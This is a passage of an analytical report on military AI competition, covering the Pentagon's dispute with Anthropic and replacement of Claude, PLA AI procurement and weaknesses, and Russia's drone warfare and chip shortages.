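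Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that a model with a company's restrictions built in might stop working during an operation. After months of negotiation failed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain in March 2026, a step that Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls unprecedented.

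The ban on Claude was hard to carry out because Maven depended on the model. The Pentagon was still using Claude to process targets in Iran after declaring its developer, Anthropic, a risk. In mid-July the Air Force ordered many of the largest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month the contractors learned they could ignore the order for the time being. The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had permission to keep using Anthropic's models despite the ban.

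The courts then split. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of the two legal designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors stop doing any business with the company, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Together, the rulings let the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' military work, but not from contractors' other business.

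By then the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude. Michael said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, and that Maven had moved "months ago". He also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both men had reason to make the change sound easy, and neither published a comparison.

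The Pentagon's lasting loss is probably small, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the US lead over China is also only a few months, and Claude did much better than OpenAI's best model in Epoch AI's November test. If Claude is as far ahead in officers' work, the Pentagon has given up part of that lead. It also spent about half a year of its engineers' time on work that added no new capability.

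Michael instead called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on a single model, whoever made it, because the leading company changes so often. With several suppliers, the department can replace one that falls behind or refuses its terms. The United States can do this because it has several companies near the frontier. A country with only one would have had to choose between accepting the company's conditions and forcing it to comply.

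Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably agree, since it has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018. A victory would clear Anthropic's name and help its business with contractors, but the Pentagon could still decline to buy Claude.

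## How far China has turned AI into military power

China's best models trail America's by several months, so its armed forces can match the American ones in AI only by putting models to use faster or by combining them with other strengths. Outsiders find it hard to judge whether they are doing so, because the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979 and publishes nothing like the Pentagon's user figures for Maven. Researchers rely on its purchasing notices, the output of Chinese factories, and the accounts of foreign crews who have met Chinese forces at sea and in the air.

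### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese strategists describe military modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation gives an army engines and armour. Informatisation connects its units through networks and data. Intelligentisation adds AI, which analyses the data and speeds up decisions. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Communist Party has since told the PLA to pursue all three at once, with a milestone in 2027, the PLA's centenary.

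Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, connect this idea to how the PLA expects to win. Its doctrine of "system destruction warfare" calls for paralysing an enemy by striking the sensors, communications and command posts that hold its forces together. A related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, would use AI to find the weak points. Against an American carrier group, for example, the PLA might first attack the satellite links that carry targeting data to the ships. Chinese planners hope AI can quickly sift through an enormous amount of data to work out which links matter most.

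American officers want much the same thing from Maven. But the PLA doubts its own officers' judgement, and Probasco and colleagues found that it sees decision-support software partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps.

### Military-civil fusion

China's state-owned arms companies have struggled to develop AI, so the PLA needs help from civilian firms. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy of linking civilian and military industry to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms manufacturers to make civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced "military-civil fusion" in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence policy. Xi mainly wants technology to flow the other way, from civilian companies and universities to the armed forces. He also wants private bidders to compete with the state arms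 firms. Beijing now uses the phrase less in public, but its aims appear unchanged.

The PLA has kept its old AI suppliers and added hundreds of small ones. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and studied the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Nearly three-quarters were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned. These companies, two-thirds of which were founded after 2010, won 764 contracts in total, more than either the state-owned firms or the research institutions. But eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were state-owned firms or research institutions with defence ties.

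These figures suggest that the PLA's links with civilian technology companies have grown stronger since the 2013 book that Ding and Dafoe cited. The change may be smaller than the figures suggest, because the researchers relied on what companies disclosed about their ownership, and many that appear private almost certainly have informal ties to the state.

The government also deserves less credit for China's AI industry than the policy's name implies. Lin (2026) argues in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that market rivalry has driven the industry as much as state direction has. Companies poach one another's researchers, and more than thirty provincial governments finance competing companies. ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 per cent in May 2024, and DeepSeek cut the price of V4 Pro by 75 per cent in 2026. The PLA benefits from this rivalry because it gets cheap, capable models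 that other customers have paid to develop.

### What the PLA has been buying

Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They translated the requests with a language model, then personally read many of those on command, intelligence and targeting.

One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar recordings, calculate the orbits of satellites, or translate Ukrainian documents. Another request was for a "deepfake" system that would collect video, audio and text in at least ten languages and replace faces in the videos. Many requests concerned finding ships and submarines or countering satellites, areas where the United States is strong and that would matter greatly in a war over Taiwan.

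Most of the projects were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. The researchers found no requests for major weapons. In the separate set of contract awards, 2,090 notices gave a price, and the total was $535.5 million:

$535.5 million / 2,090 ≈ $256,000 per contract

At that price the PLA can try many ideas and drop the failures, as the American officials Steckler describes wish they could when buying drones. Many requests exclude companies less than three years old, which works against this approach, but the PLA has evidently made exceptions, since it buys models from DeepSeek, founded in 2023.

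The public contracts come to about $270 million a year. *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026) cites a 2020 estimate that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, about six times as much. If that estimate was roughly right, the public contracts cover only a small part of the spending, and the secret part probably includes the most advanced work.

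A request also shows only what a unit wanted, so Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether suppliers delivered anything that worked or whether soldiers used it. Other researchers will struggle to check their reading, because the documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

### DeepSeek and other Chinese models

The PLA began asking for DeepSeek's models within months of R1's release. In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks and defence, that would work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick describe this and several later requests in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In August a unit sought a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other requests involved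 controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and producing propaganda for "psychological attack". The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of documents from about six months of 2025 that named DeepSeek's models.

If suppliers met the usual deadlines, some Chinese military units had tools built on DeepSeek before the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025. That would be impressively fast, but the Pentagon gave its whole staff one service, while Chinese units seem to order their own tools separately. Ordering separately lets units experiment quickly, but it could leave the PLA with hundreds of programs that don't work together.

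The models in these documents are not always China's best either. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which American law bars from sale to China, to run a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and an Alibaba model with 32 billion. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has forty times as many parameters as the DeepSeek model. A small model is easier to run on a closed network and may be good enough for translation. Still, the request suggests that some Chinese military researchers, like many American officials, use models well behind their own country's best.

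### Drones, their parts and ships

The case that China could take the lead depends more on its manufacturing than on its AI models. The Chinese company DJI makes roughly 70 per cent of the world's commercial drones, and McFaul and Bresnick have seen PLA requests for DJI drones and for robot dogs from Unitree, another Chinese company. China also dominates the supply of small motors, batteries and cameras, and makes about 90 per cent of the rare-earth magnets used in the motors.

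Beijing has shown how it could use this position. In October 2024 it sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, after the company sold drones to Taiwan. Skydio lost its battery supplier and rationed customers to one battery per drone for months. In a war, China could cut off every American manufacturer at once.

China would still have to get its drones across the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. The small attack drones that Ukraine uses by the thousand rarely fly more than 20 or 30 kilometres, so the PLA would need larger drones, or ships and aircraft to carry the small ones. The PLA is at least studying the problem, and *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how it has turned lessons from the war in Ukraine into changes in training, procurement, equipment and force structure.

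China showed some of its larger designs at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* lists unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft that would fly alongside piloted jets. The United States began flying its own prototypes for that role at about the same time. The aircraft's usefulness in combat will depend on their software, which cannot be judged from a parade.

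The Pentagon's annual report on the PLA, released that December, called China's wider military build-up "historic", according to *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025). The report projected that China would have nine aircraft carriers by 2035, up from three, compared with America's eleven.

Ma (2026), in *China’s military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*, puts China's navy at more than 400 ships, a third more than the American fleet. The ship count overstates China's relative strength, because American warships are larger on average. But China's shipyards build more than half of the world's merchant tonnage, while American yards build well under 1 per cent, so China could replace its losses much faster in a long war.

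AI could make China's factories more valuable. A country that builds ships and aircraft faster than it can train crews gets little from the extra ones unless software can operate them. China has plenty of factories but few experienced crews, so good autonomous systems might help it more than they help the United States, even if the American software is better.

### The estimate that China buys more equipment

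CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) reported on 4 December that China had overtaken the United States in purchases of military equipment. The Long Term Strategy Group, the Washington defence consultancy that produced the figures, estimated that the PLA spent $158 billion on equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, and that China first moved ahead in 2022, by about $3 billion.

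The Jerusalem Post's *China overtakes US in spending on defense procurement* quotes the group's warning that, if the trends continue, American forces will face an opponent "better armed in both quantitative and qualitative terms." The article puts total military budgets for 2025 at $954 billion for the United States and $336 billion for China. Much of the American money pays for operations, civilian staff and equipment upkeep.

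The word "spent" is misleading here. Jackie Deal, who founded the group, said it had estimated what the United States would have to pay for systems comparable to China's, rather than converting Chinese spending into dollars. To use invented prices, if China builds a destroyer for $1 billion and a similar American ship would cost $2.5 billion, the destroyer adds $2.5 billion to the Chinese total.

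Valuing Chinese equipment at American prices is a sensible way to compare armed forces, because it measures what each side gets rather than what it pays. But if delays in American shipyards raise the price of a destroyer to $3 billion, estimated Chinese spending rises by half a billion dollars even though China has built nothing more. The estimate also depends on which equipment analysts treat as comparable. If they price a Chinese fighter like an American one with better engines, they exaggerate its value.

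A lead of $6 billion is about 4 per cent of the American figure, so fairly small errors of this kind could erase it. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024) found that earlier estimates often compared unlike items and adjusted for China's lower costs in categories where it had no cost advantage. In 2022 Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, called "threat inflation" a major problem in judging China's forces, though he was not responding to this estimate. Even if China is slightly behind, near equality in yearly purchases would be a remarkable change. But it would not make the two arsenals equal, because the United States also has the equipment it bought in earlier decades.

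### What foreign crews have seen

China's new equipment will be less effective if its forces cannot use it well. In November 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, published *Peace Disease*, a study of the PLA's weaknesses by Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026). The title comes from a Chinese expression for what happens to an army that has gone too long without fighting. 吳 (2026) notes in *美智庫細數中國6大軟肋*, a Taiwanese news report on the study, that the PLA's own newspaper has used the expression since 2018.

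Jones and colleagues interviewed sailors, pilots, soldiers and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines, Taiwan and elsewhere, many of whom had dealt with the PLA directly. They also used written sources, including Chinese ones. They conclude that the PLA could have serious trouble in several areas, including command. A Chinese unit has both a military commander and a political commissar, who represents the Communist Party. The party values this arrangement because it keeps the army loyal, but in battle the two officers may disagree or wait for each other. The services are also still learning to fight together.

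Another weakness is dynamic targeting, which means finding, hitting and assessing targets that nobody planned for. Observers told the researchers that China's air force is much better at hitting stationary targets than moving ones. That would matter a great deal in a Pacific war, where the most important targets would include American ships.

According to Ma's account of the study, the Chinese air force last shot down a crewed aircraft in 1967, and officers often script exercises or make them too easy because one mistake can end a career. Chinese studies have called some pilot training "nanny-style", and one Chinese scholar complained that exercises lacked the "smell of gunpowder".

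Timothy Heath, a China specialist at RAND quoted in Egypt Independent, found that PLA troops also spend up to 40 per cent of their training time on political subjects. Xi's anti-corruption purges have removed many senior commanders, including members of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. According to *Peace Disease*, loyal but less capable officers may be replacing them. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026), from the US Marine Corps University, predicts that the purges will hamper large joint operations but hardly affect ordinary units.

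Jones and colleagues looked for weaknesses because they thought other studies dwelt too much on China's strengths, but they still say that the PLA has improved almost across the board. T2COM G-2 (2026), a US Army intelligence office, credits a decade of training reforms with major improvements in joint operations. The interviews are also limited by what the interviewees could see. A Japanese pilot who meets a Chinese fighter over the East China Sea can judge how well its pilot flies, but not how a headquarters would coordinate an invasion.

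Combat experience does not guarantee success either. Russia had fought in Georgia, Ukraine and Syria before 2022, but its full-scale invasion of Ukraine still went badly. American forces have fought often, but against far weaker opponents than China.

### Dennis Blair and the invasion of Taiwan

Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who commanded American forces in the Pacific and later became director of national intelligence, thinks Americans have become too frightened of China. His essay *The Mirage of China's Military Edge* appeared alongside Scharre's gloomier one in *Who Will Win The Next War?*, the July/August 2026 issue of Foreign Affairs. Blair argues that China cannot conquer Taiwan and probably will not be able to soon, mainly because its navy has too few ships to land an army on a defended coast. He also thinks pressure short of an invasion would probably fail, but he wants Taiwan and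 its allies to keep strengthening their defences.

Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China’s Military*, agrees that an invasion would be extremely difficult but thinks Blair is too sure of the outcome. Blair points to a shortage of naval landing ships, and Shugart replies that China has spent years preparing civilian ones. Its car ferries have launched amphibious armoured vehicles directly into the sea during exercises. China has also built bridges that let ferries unload without a port, and it has many civilian landing craft, which it practises with. The Pentagon report that Blair cites for the shortage mentions the civilian ships immediately afterwards.

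Shugart is right that counting only naval ships understates what China could carry. But the ferries might not arrive, because they are large, slow and unarmoured. Software like Maven would help the defenders find them, though the defenders would also need enough anti-ship missiles left to fire at them. A better Chinese AI model would do little to protect the ferries. If Blair is right about the shortage of landing ships, China could catch up in AI, or even pull ahead, and still be unable to take the island.

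### Which weaknesses AI could reduce

Chinese defence experts have doubts about China's military AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, based on Chinese journal articles, reports their worries about protecting networks, keeping communications working in a major war, and building AI that commanders can trust. American officers have similar worries. The Chinese experts also worry about how the PLA collects and manages data, the quality of its best sensors, and its weak testing standards.

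The table compares the weaknesses in *Peace Disease* with what AI could plausibly do about them.

| Weakness | How AI could help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting moving targets | Track ships and missile launchers by combining many sensors | The sensors have to survive the first days of a war |
| Finding submarines | Pick out faint sounds in sonar recordings | American submarines are very quiet, and China has been slow to build modern equipment for hunting them |
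| Joint operations | Give every service the same picture of the battle | The services have little practice in unscripted fighting together |
| Command | Suggest options to inexperienced officers | Commanders and commissars may still disagree, or fear blame |
| Supplying distant forces | Plan routes and predict breakdowns | China has few overseas bases and limited air and sea transport |
| Corruption | Flag suspicious accounts and maintenance records | Defective equipment stays defective until somebody replaces it |

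AI could probably help the PLA most with moving targets. The work is mostly recognising objects in sensor data, which software already does well. The PLA's requests show that it is trying to use AI for this.

Command is a harder problem, and AI could make it worse. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’*, describes an army whose culture is dominated by loyalty to the party. Leaders who distrust their junior officers may use AI to make more decisions at headquarters. This would depend on working networks, which Jones and colleagues recommend that the United States attack early in a war to confuse the PLA's commanders. Officers who had always followed the software's advice would then have to make decisions without it.

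False records are a less obvious problem. The CSIS study mentions fabricated maintenance books and falsified training certificates. An AI system trained on them will overestimate how many aircraft can fly and how well their crews can shoot, and its plans will look more precise than they are.

### What outsiders cannot observe

The most important facts about Chinese military AI are hidden from foreign researchers, who don't know how many soldiers use it, how well it works when an enemy jams it, or what the PLA has built in secret.

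Where evidence is lacking, war games rely on guesses. Lyle Morris, who has taken part in dozens of them, writes in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (2026) that participants repeatedly ask how China would react to a particular American move. In American war games, Americans usually answer that question.

RAND (2025) notes that analysts have had no first-hand evidence since 1979 of how the PLA fights, so they study its writings, training and exercises. Such indirect evidence can lead them to overestimate or underestimate a military. Before 2022, many experts looked at Russia's modern weapons and greatly overestimated how easily it would overrun Ukraine. Someone who looks only at the PLA's scripted exercises could underestimate the PLA.

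China's leaders may not know much more than outsiders do about how well the PLA's AI works. American commanders learned the limits of their targeting software in the war with Iran, but the PLA has had no comparable test of its own AI. Its officers can lose their careers over one mistake, so they have good reason to report that everything works.

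## Where Russia stands

Russia is in nearly the opposite position to China. Its forces have tested AI in combat for years, but its companies cannot build a competitive frontier model. This makes it the best available test of whether a country without a strong AI industry can reach military parity. China's closeness to the United States is weak evidence on that question, because China has its own chipmakers, giant technology companies and thousands of AI researchers. If Russia can keep up militarily using borrowed technology, parity could extend to all three powers; otherwise, it will probably be limited to the United States and China.

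Russian officials do not accept that their country is far behind. Sergey Boyarsky, who heads the information policy committee of Russia's lower house, said in July 2026 that Russia was one of three countries in the AI race. Putin, who predicted in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world, now ranks Russia among the three countries able to build their own models for government and defence, according to United24 Media's *Russia says its AI lacks the brains but excels at traditional values*. American intelligence agencies are more worried about China, which they called "the most capable competitor" in AI in their 2026 threat assessment (Defense One, 2026).

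### Models, chips and money

| Measure | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag behind the best models | Leads | 3 to 8 months | 3 to 5 years |
| Place in Stanford's 2024 AI ranking of 36 countries | 1st | 2nd | 28th |
| Research and development as a share of GDP, 2023 | About 3.5% | 2.6% | 0.94% |

The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* cites Russia's own estimate of three to five years from a website of the Higher School of Economics, a state university in Moscow. Russia's ranking and the figures for Russian and Chinese research spending come from the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*.

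The gap in money is enormous. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) puts all Russian companies' combined budget for AI hardware at $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned capital spending of $635 billion to $665 billion for 2026, at least 250 times as much. Suppose that Russia therefore has 1/250 of the leader's computing power. If training efficiency triples each year, as Kyle Dotterrer estimates, Russia would need

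log 250 / log 3 ≈ 5.0 years

to repeat the leader's best training run. Budgets are only a rough guide to computing power, and some of the American money pays for other things, but the answer is close to the Russian estimate.

Russia also struggles to get advanced chips at any price. Its imports of graphics processors and other AI chips in 2024 were 84 per cent below their pre-war level, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis in To Vima's *Putin wanted AI supremacy*, though the figure misses some shipments through third countries. An expert with inside knowledge of Sber, the state-controlled bank that leads Russia's AI effort, told RFE/RL (2025) that the bank had collected about 9,000 processors since February 2022. Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 in 2024 alone. Russia's unofficial imports have fallen from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, according to a count cited by bne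 IntelliNews.

Russia has no factories that could make up for its shortage of chips. It designed its own Baikal and Elbrus processors, but TSMC made them in Taiwan and stopped deliveries after the invasion of Ukraine. More than 300,000 finished or partly finished Baikal chips were stranded there. Chinese factories won't take over the work because they fear American sanctions, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. Baikal's own AI chips should appear around 2029 or 2030.

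Even the government's plans are modest. It wants Russia to have one exaflop of computing capacity, or 10¹⁸ operations a second, by 2030. About 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips could reach that at the low precision used in AI training, or about 15,000 at the high precision usual in scientific computing. Finishing a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 of these chips.

Sanctions explain only part of this weakness. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames weak property rights and courts that do not protect owners from the state. Successful founders prefer to build their companies elsewhere. Arkady Volozh, who founded the Russian internet company Yandex, also set up Nebius, a company based in the Netherlands that sells AI computing power to Microsoft. The historian Loren Graham told a Russian business forum in 2016 that the country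 wanted "the milk without the cow", meaning new technology without the institutions that help produce it. If Kiselev is right, Russia would not produce a rival to OpenAI even if the sanctions ended.

### What the war has taught Russia

Russia is much stronger in drones. *The Next Russia Threat* (Kofman, 2026) reports that it made more than 70,000 large one-way attack drones in 2025 and has ordered at least 100,000 more for 2026. It launches about 6,500 a month, or 78,000 a year, so its stock could grow even while the war continues. It also makes millions of smaller drones a year, while the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme is for 30,000.

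Some of the best Russian designs came from outside the established arms industry. Volunteers built the first Molniya, a simple attack drone made of foam and plywood, in garage workshops. After it worked in battle, the state paid to mass-produce it. Kronshtadt, a company that depends on government contracts, promised drone swarms and advanced AI, but Ukrainian forces repeatedly shot down its large Orion drone. By August 2025, observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

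CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* puts the price of the Molniya drone at about $300 initially, and about $5,000 for a version with better cameras and a satellite link. The Lancet, an established Russian attack drone, costs about $50,000. In September 2025, Russian forces launched roughly 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

Russia has spread new tactics in a similar way. In August 2024 the defence ministry created Rubicon, a drone centre that absorbed some of the best volunteer units. Its operators attack the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian drone crews depend on, then set up schools near the front to teach other units. Rubicon is now the leading formation of the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch established in 2025. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in January 2026 that Russia aimed to double these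 forces that year and reach about 210,000 people by 2030, according to a report cited by C2COE, a NATO-accredited research centre.

Ukraine still tends to innovate before Russia does. In early 2025, Russian military scholars thought their software for managing drones was one and a half to two years behind Ukraine's Delta, which combines information from drones, satellites and other sources on one map. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes how Russian volunteers helped narrow the gap through Glaz/Groza, a set of programs that cuts the time between finding a target and shelling it from hours to minutes. By August 2025, many Russian drone and artillery units were using it.

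Kofman estimates that each side typically copies the other's new tactics or technology within three to four months. Russia's much longer lag behind Delta suggests that software that has to connect a whole army takes longer to copy than a single device or tactic.

### How far AI guides the drones

The clearest benefit of AI so far is that more drones reach their targets. In a March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs four drones for three hits instead of about 20. Bondar describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, although her ranges allow for up to eightfold. The true figure also changes as each side finds new defences.

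Ukraine achieved this without a frontier laboratory by retraining publicly available AI models on its own combat data, Breaking Defense (2025) reports. Russia also has combat data and can use the same kinds of models. Since at least mid-2023, both countries have worked on drones that recognise objects in their camera footage, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025).

Simple AI guidance is now common on both sides. If the radio link fails, every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone can continue towards the target its operator selected. Ukraine routinely uses target recognition and navigation software, and Kofman writes that cheap attack drones with automated targeting are "wreaking havoc" on Russian supply lines.

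But most drones still need a human pilot. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people for a strike by one small drone, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who approves the attack. Guidance for the final approach therefore reduces drone losses more than it reduces the number of people needed. An army that could do without most of those people would gain much more, especially one as short of trained soldiers as Russia's.

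Russia seems to have gone furthest in that direction. Some V2U drones that Ukrainian forces recovered in late 2025 had no equipment that would let an operator control them. In May 2025 seven V2Us apparently left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators say that AI had chosen the drone's final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of a *New York Times* report.

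Ukraine is at war with Russia and so has reasons to publicise such cases. Whether the drones count as fully autonomous depends on the standard. Bondar (April 2026) says that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system". According to the later paper, nobody has yet fielded a drone that can take a goal and work out the rest for itself, though Russia has come closest. A drone that picks its own target meets the easier standard, even if it chooses badly. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) treats the July attack as a Russian first, but the drone hit a wall and killed bystanders, so the attack is poor evidence of military value.

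Russia's military AI is also uneven. Russian specialists rate their image and sound recognition as close to ready or already proven in the field, but they consider software that analyses text still experimental. American forces use language models to draft and sort targeting paperwork, and Russia is probably much further behind in this area than in drone guidance. T2COM (2025), a US Army intelligence paper from December, called Russia's deployment of AI-enabled weapons "varied, but insufficient".

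### Borrowed chips, parts and models

Drones need only small processors, which Russia can still get. Bondar examined 705 parts useful for AI that Ukrainians had recovered from Russian drones. American brands made up about 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory chips, while Chinese brands accounted for less than 9 per cent of all the parts. These figures are based on where each manufacturer has its headquarters, but many of the American parts reach Russia through China and Hong Kong, its main supply route since the 2022 sanctions.

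The most useful of these parts may be Nvidia's Jetson Orin, which Nvidia describes as a low-cost product for civilian robots and machine vision, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (2026). In August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reported one in a new Russian cruise missile and said it might indicate the use of AI. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that by November Ukrainians had found such modules in several types of Russian weapon. Governments will find it hard to stop this trade because robot makers around the world buy the same modules.

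Servers for data centres are easier to track, but some have still reached Russia. In 2024 India was Russia's second-largest source of restricted technology, after China. Its exports included advanced servers with $300 million worth of Nvidia chips, some of them sent through drug companies.

Russian companies save on training by starting from open-weight models, mostly Chinese ones. Yandex says its latest model took about a tenth as long to train because it began with the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. T-Bank, a Russian online bank, says the same approach can save up to 90 per cent of the cost. Sber trained its own model, GigaChat, but the developers acknowledge that China's DeepSeek V3 inspired it. bne IntelliNews treats GigaChat as the only technically Russian model among the main ones, while the Russia Program says Sber's models are reportedly based on Chinese ones too.

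Yandex's cloud service shows how heavily Russian businesses rely on Chinese models. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models handled 54 per cent of the text, while the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek handled 21.2 and 13.5 per cent, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). OpenAI's open-weight model handled 7.5 per cent. If all of Yandex's models began as Qwen, models of Chinese origin handled nearly nine-tenths of the text.

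The armed forces follow the same approach. Russian developers adapt Qwen, DeepSeek, the American Llama and the French Mistral to run on closed military networks. This could shorten Russia's lag in models from years to months. But the best open-weight models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, would fill about 35 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If Sber's 9,000 processors were all of that kind and did nothing else, they could hold about 250 copies. That would be plenty for intelligence analysts or a team of hackers, but far fewer than an American company can run.

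### Fast follower or dependent of China

Russia quickly follows others' advances in drones, where it can copy a working design, buy the parts and build in large numbers. The Russia Program argues that in frontier AI, Russia is exchanging dependence on the United States for dependence on China. This shift is furthest along in models and is starting in chips. The Russian bank VTB began installing Chinese chips in March 2026, according to T-invariant's *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips*, and Sber is looking for Chinese chips to run its GigaChat model.

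China has more power over Russia's access to AI hardware than over its access to models. If Beijing stopped publishing new models, Russian developers would keep the ones they had and could turn to American or European ones, though they might fall further behind. But chips wear out, Russia cannot make replacements, and Chinese manufacturers serve their domestic customers first. China can therefore limit Russia's computing power without an embargo, by making Russian buyers wait.

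In return, Russia can offer China combat experience and data. Chinese forces lack recent combat experience, while Russia has years of it and has been collecting drone video and strike results since 2025 to train its AI. Iran has already benefited from Russian experience. It supplied the original Shahed drones, Russia modified them, and in 2026 Iran reportedly used the Russian-made version against the United Arab Emirates. Nobody outside the Russian and Chinese governments knows how much combat data Russia shares with China, but the exchange could help China's AI more than Russia's.

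### What Russia can still do

Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, calls Russia "a power in decline" but expects its army to become a major threat to NATO again within five to seven years. He estimates that at least 400,000 Russian soldiers have died in Ukraine and 600,000 to 800,000 have been seriously wounded. Yet the active force has grown from about 850,000 to 1.3 million. Russia will spend roughly $180 billion on defence in 2026, which buys as much as $400 billion to $500 billion would elsewhere because wages and prices are lower in Russia.

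Kofman doesn't think drones make up for everything the Russian army has lost. Many of the officers who knew how to lead large offensives are dead, and new assault troops often get no more than two weeks' training. Russian units now send one or two soldiers forward at a time. Better guidance can help a drone hit a tank, but it can't replace commanders who have led a division in battle. Much of the army's equipment also came from Soviet stocks that Russia can use only once.

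Kiselev and Kofman can both be right, because Kiselev writes about the economy and Kofman about the army. A stagnant economy may still support a dangerous army for a decade, especially if the government spends 8 per cent of GDP on defence. But Russia's record with Delta and its shortage of chips suggest that it couldn't keep up with a new kind of AI that needed far more computing power than today's drones do.

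Whether Russia can match NATO therefore depends on the kind of war. NATO is stronger overall, particularly in the air and at sea, but its forces have little experience fighting under constant drone attack. Kofman writes that Ukrainian drone units have joined NATO exercises over the past year and consistently found the allies unprepared. In a land war near Russia's borders, better American AI models might do little at first to reduce NATO's losses.

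Even without its nuclear weapons, Russia could inflict very heavy losses in a European war, supply drones to other enemies of the United States, and use open-weight models to look for weaknesses in Western networks. It would be at a much greater disadvantage in a contest between millions of AI agents, because it can download the models but lacks the chips to run them at that scale.

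## Whether nuclear weapons and sabotage would block a decisive lead

Russia is years behind in frontier AI, but it could still destroy American cities within an hour. A leading country that wanted to dictate terms to Russia or China would have to finish building its AI before worried rivals wrecked the project, and then find a way to prevent nuclear retaliation.

### Second-strike capability

Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, matters more than the size of an arsenal. If enough of a country's weapons would survive to destroy several of the attacker's cities, attacking it would be suicidal, however many warheads the attacker had left.

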